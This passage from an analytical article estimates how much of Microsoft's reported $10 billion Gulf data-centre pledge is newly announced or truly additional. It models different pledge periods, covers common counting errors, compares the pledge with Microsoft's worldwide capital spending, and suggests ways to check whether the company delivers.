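The UAE plan runs from January 2026 to the end of 2029. The pledge may have started in January or in late September, and it may end in 2029 or 2030. The table shows the effect of each combination if Microsoft spends the $7.9 billion evenly. At that pace, it would spend about $1.4 billion before 23 September 2026 and the remaining $6.5 billion from then on. Where the pledge includes 2030, the table adds another year of UAE spending at the same pace, or about $2 billion.

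| Period the pledge covers | UAE plan money in the pledge | UAE spending in 2030 | Newly announced | Left after UAE spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 to end of 2029 | $7.9 billion | not included | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| Late September 2026 to end of 2029 | $6.5 billion | not included | $3.5 billion | $3.5 billion |
| January 2026 to end of 2030 | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
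| Late September 2026 to end of 2030 | $6.5 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.6 billion |

These are illustrations, and the last column uses unrounded figures.

The newly announced amount depends on the pledge's start date but not its end date, because no earlier public commitment covered UAE spending in 2030, so any such spending counts as newly announced. But if the pledge includes 2030, much of the newly announced money could go to maintaining Microsoft's existing pace of spending in the UAE, leaving little for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait.

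A January start seems more likely because only that reading fits Bloomberg's figure of about $2 billion in new money. The main evidence for a September start is the phrase "between now and 2030" in the Reuters report published by Geo News. That is the reporter's wording, not a quotation from Smith, and it may not have been meant as an exact accounting period.

The pledge's end date is harder to determine. If the pledge covers January 2026 to the end of 2030, a $10 billion total would leave only about $100 million after UAE spending, far too little to equip the Saudi region, maintain the Qatari one and build in Kuwait. In that case, either the total must be well above $10 billion or UAE spending must slow by 2030. A slowdown is plausible, because Microsoft may not have approved any UAE construction that far ahead. If it only kept its existing UAE sites running in 2030, at about $0.6 billion,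 $1.5 billion would be left.

Microsoft is also unlikely to spend evenly. The 200-megawatt expansion with Khazna was due to start opening before the end of 2026, so the company may have bought a lot of equipment early. If it had spent $2.5 billion of the UAE plan by 23 September, a pledge starting that day would contain only $5.4 billion from the plan, and the newly announced part would be $4.6 billion. If the pledge instead starts in January, the timing of the spending makes no difference, because the pledge contains the full $7.9 billion.

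### What the remaining money has to cover

The remainder, most likely $2.1 billion, has to pay for nearly everything Microsoft does in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait during the period. Over four years, that is about $525 million a year for the three countries combined, roughly a quarter of planned spending in the UAE.

The money must cover equipping and running the Saudi region, maintaining the Qatari one and building a region in Kuwait. It may also have to cover wartime measures such as extra cybersecurity staff and stronger protection for buildings. Any increase in the UAE budget since November 2025 would also come out of this money.

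The $400 million for cables is probably separate. If Microsoft included it, $1.7 billion would be left for everything else. Running costs make up about 30% of the UAE plan. The same proportion in the other three countries would be about $500 million, leaving $1.2 billion for buildings and equipment there.

That $1.2 billion would be tight for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, however Microsoft split it. To take an invented example, if the Saudi sites needed $600 million of equipment and Qatar needed $200 million of replacement servers, Microsoft would have $400 million left to build and equip a Kuwaiti region. Amazon plans to spend $5.3 billion, more than 13 times as much, on its Saudi region and related training.

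Some of the $2.1 billion may not be strictly new either, because it will pay for things Microsoft had already promised in Saudi Arabia and Qatar without giving a price. If those promises account for $800 million of it, only $1.3 billion of the pledge is for things Microsoft had not already promised. The $2.1 billion is therefore best understood as spending for which Microsoft had not previously given a public figure.

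### How much is additional

The additional part is probably smaller again, because companies usually approve large projects before they announce them. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so it had probably set a budget for the year to June 2027 before Smith spoke to Reuters. If that budget included servers for the Saudi region, those servers are not additional.

Microsoft may also have signed contracts that aren't public. At the end of June 2026 it had $329.1 billion of data centre leases worldwide that had not yet begun, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *美股業績丨微軟季度Azure雲端收入增逾40% 資本開支少於預期*. It had made more than $130 billion of those commitments in the previous three months. No public breakdown by country exists, but Microsoft would have planned to pay rent on any Gulf sites among them well before 23 September.

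If Microsoft's internal plans in August 2026 included $1.6 billion for Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait, and the company raised this to $2.1 billion for the pledge, the additional spending would be $500 million, or 5% of the $10 billion. If the plans included only $900 million, it would be $1.2 billion, or 12%. The public evidence fits both cases.

The additional part could exceed the newly announced part only if Microsoft had privately cut its published plans and then restored them, which Smith's account makes unlikely.

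Smith said Microsoft was adding to its pre-war plans, though some of the addition may date from the spring or summer. The cables, which are probably outside the $10 billion, could account for all of it. Smith's statement would then be true even if Microsoft had added nothing to the $10 billion.

Rising prices could also take up some of the added spending. On the July earnings call, Hood said higher component prices had contributed to Microsoft's capital expenditure in the latest quarter.

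### Common counting errors

If the pledge starts in January 2026, the combined total from 2023 onwards is about $17.3 billion, made up of just over $7.3 billion for the UAE from 2023 to 2025 and the $10 billion pledge. That total includes the G42 shares but leaves out anything Microsoft spent in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait before 2026, for which it does not appear to have published any figures. The largest likely error is to add the pledge to the $15.2 billion that Microsoft announced for the UAE in November 2025, which gives $25.2 billion and counts the $7.9 billion UAE plan twice.

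Construction may account for less than a quarter of the $10 billion. If the whole pledge has the same mix as the UAE plan, about $7 billion is capital expenditure and $3 billion is running costs. If two thirds of the capital expenditure goes on processors and other short-lived assets, as it did worldwide in the latest quarter, about $2.3 billion would go on data centre sites and other long-lived assets.

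Counting partners' money causes a similar problem. Microsoft is not known to have any part in the $20 billion venture between Qai and Brookfield, so there is no known basis for adding that sum to Microsoft's $10 billion and reporting a $30 billion AI programme involving Microsoft.

The $2.1 billion remainder equals the amount that a Saudi minister attributed to Microsoft in 2023, but the match is weak evidence of a connection because it depends on the pledge being worth exactly $10 billion and starting in January 2026. A total of $10.3 billion would leave $2.4 billion.

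The pledge is money Microsoft plans to spend, though it is easy to misread as money from Gulf investors or as income for Gulf economies. In November 2025 Microsoft wrote that its UAE total was "not money raised in the UAE" but money it was spending there. That distinction is useful because the region's sovereign wealth funds finance many AI projects. A large share of what Microsoft spends on a Gulf data centre goes to foreign chip and server makers, so the local economy receives much less than the headline amount.

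Hale's headline about "new multi-billion dollar sums" is still accurate despite most of these objections, because even $2.1 billion is a multi-billion-dollar sum. It would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the whole $10 billion is new.

### Comparison with Microsoft's worldwide spending

Microsoft's capital expenditure was more than $145 billion in the financial year that ended in June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The pledge also includes running costs, so comparing the two figures directly would exaggerate the Gulf's share. If 70% of the $10 billion is capital expenditure spread over four years, the Gulf would receive $1.75 billion a year, or about 1.2% of the worldwide figure.

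If the same 70% share applies, about $1.5 billion of the newly announced $2.1 billion is capital expenditure. Microsoft spent that much worldwide every four days in its latest financial year.

On the July call, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company had added a gigawatt of data centre capacity in three months and opened 88 data centres in a year. Microsoft's largest known project in the Gulf, the 200-megawatt expansion in the UAE, equals a fifth of the capacity added in those three months.

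The UAE's share of Microsoft's spending also seems to be falling. Constellation Research reported that the company's worldwide capital expenditure in the June quarter was 70% higher than a year earlier. Under the 2025 UAE plan, average yearly capital expenditure there falls by about 10%. To match its growth elsewhere, Microsoft would need to have raised its UAE budget substantially since that plan.

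These proportions make the pledge easy for Microsoft to afford and the new portion hard for outsiders to detect in its accounts. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital expenditure for calendar 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion because it changed the assumed life of its buildings. That accounting adjustment, roughly $15 billion, was about one and a half times the entire Gulf pledge.

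techstock01 quotes Hood as saying that, apart from the adjustment, Microsoft's expectations for 2026 were unchanged. The war was five months old by then. If the company had already decided to spend more in the Gulf that year, it may have offset the increase by spending less elsewhere, without raising its total spending. The increase could also have been too small to affect a forecast that Microsoft appears to round to the nearest $5 billion.

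### How to check whether Microsoft delivers

Microsoft's annual report is unlikely to help much in identifying new investment. The report it filed in July 2026 lists eight significant subsidiaries, four in the United States and four in Ireland. It lists none in the Gulf, but that only means that any subsidiaries there are too small to require an entry.

The company's recent annual reports also divide its long-lived assets by country, but they name only countries that hold more than 10% of the total. A tenth of one year's capital expenditure alone is $14.5 billion, more than the whole pledge, so no Gulf country is likely to appear. The reports assign assets to the country of the legal entity that controls them, so if an Irish subsidiary controlled servers in Dubai, they would count as Irish assets.

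Microsoft could settle most of the question by publishing a statement like the one it issued for the UAE in November 2025, with a start date, an end date and separate figures for capital and running costs. An updated figure for the UAE would help, because anyone could compare it with the $7.9 billion. If the pledge started in January 2026 and Microsoft spends evenly to the end of 2029, it should have spent about $5 billion across the four countries by the end of 2027. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it has met the target unless it publishes a total.

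Region openings are much easier to observe than spending. The Saudi region will be open when customers can run software in Dammam, whatever Microsoft has spent on it, but its opening will fulfil a promise from 2023. An opening in Kuwait would fulfil a plan from March 2025, although it would also show that Microsoft had found money for a project with no earlier budget. Better evidence of additional spending would be a construction contract signed after 23 September 2026 for a site that Microsoft had not mentioned before that date. Even then, the company might have been planning the site privately for some time.

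Local partners may reveal more than Microsoft does. If Khazna or Meeza reported a new long-term lease to Microsoft and its capacity in megawatts, outsiders could estimate the rent. A power company might also disclose the size of a new grid connection. This evidence would show how much equipment Microsoft could install, but not how much it had installed.

Microsoft still needs chip licences for Saudi Arabia but no longer needs them for the UAE, so they have become less useful as evidence in the UAE. A large Saudi licence would suggest that Microsoft planned to put more AI equipment in Dammam, but would not prove that the chips had arrived. The US government does not normally publish individual licences, and the detailed UAE figures came from Microsoft's own post.

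For the cables, the best evidence would be landing permits, seabed surveys and contracts with cable manufacturers. Permit applications often list a cable's owners and landing points, and a manufacturer may announce when it expects to finish. US regulators publish detailed applications for cables that land in the United States, but a cable from the Gulf to Europe would not need one. If Microsoft leases fibres in someone else's cable, its name may not appear in any public filing.
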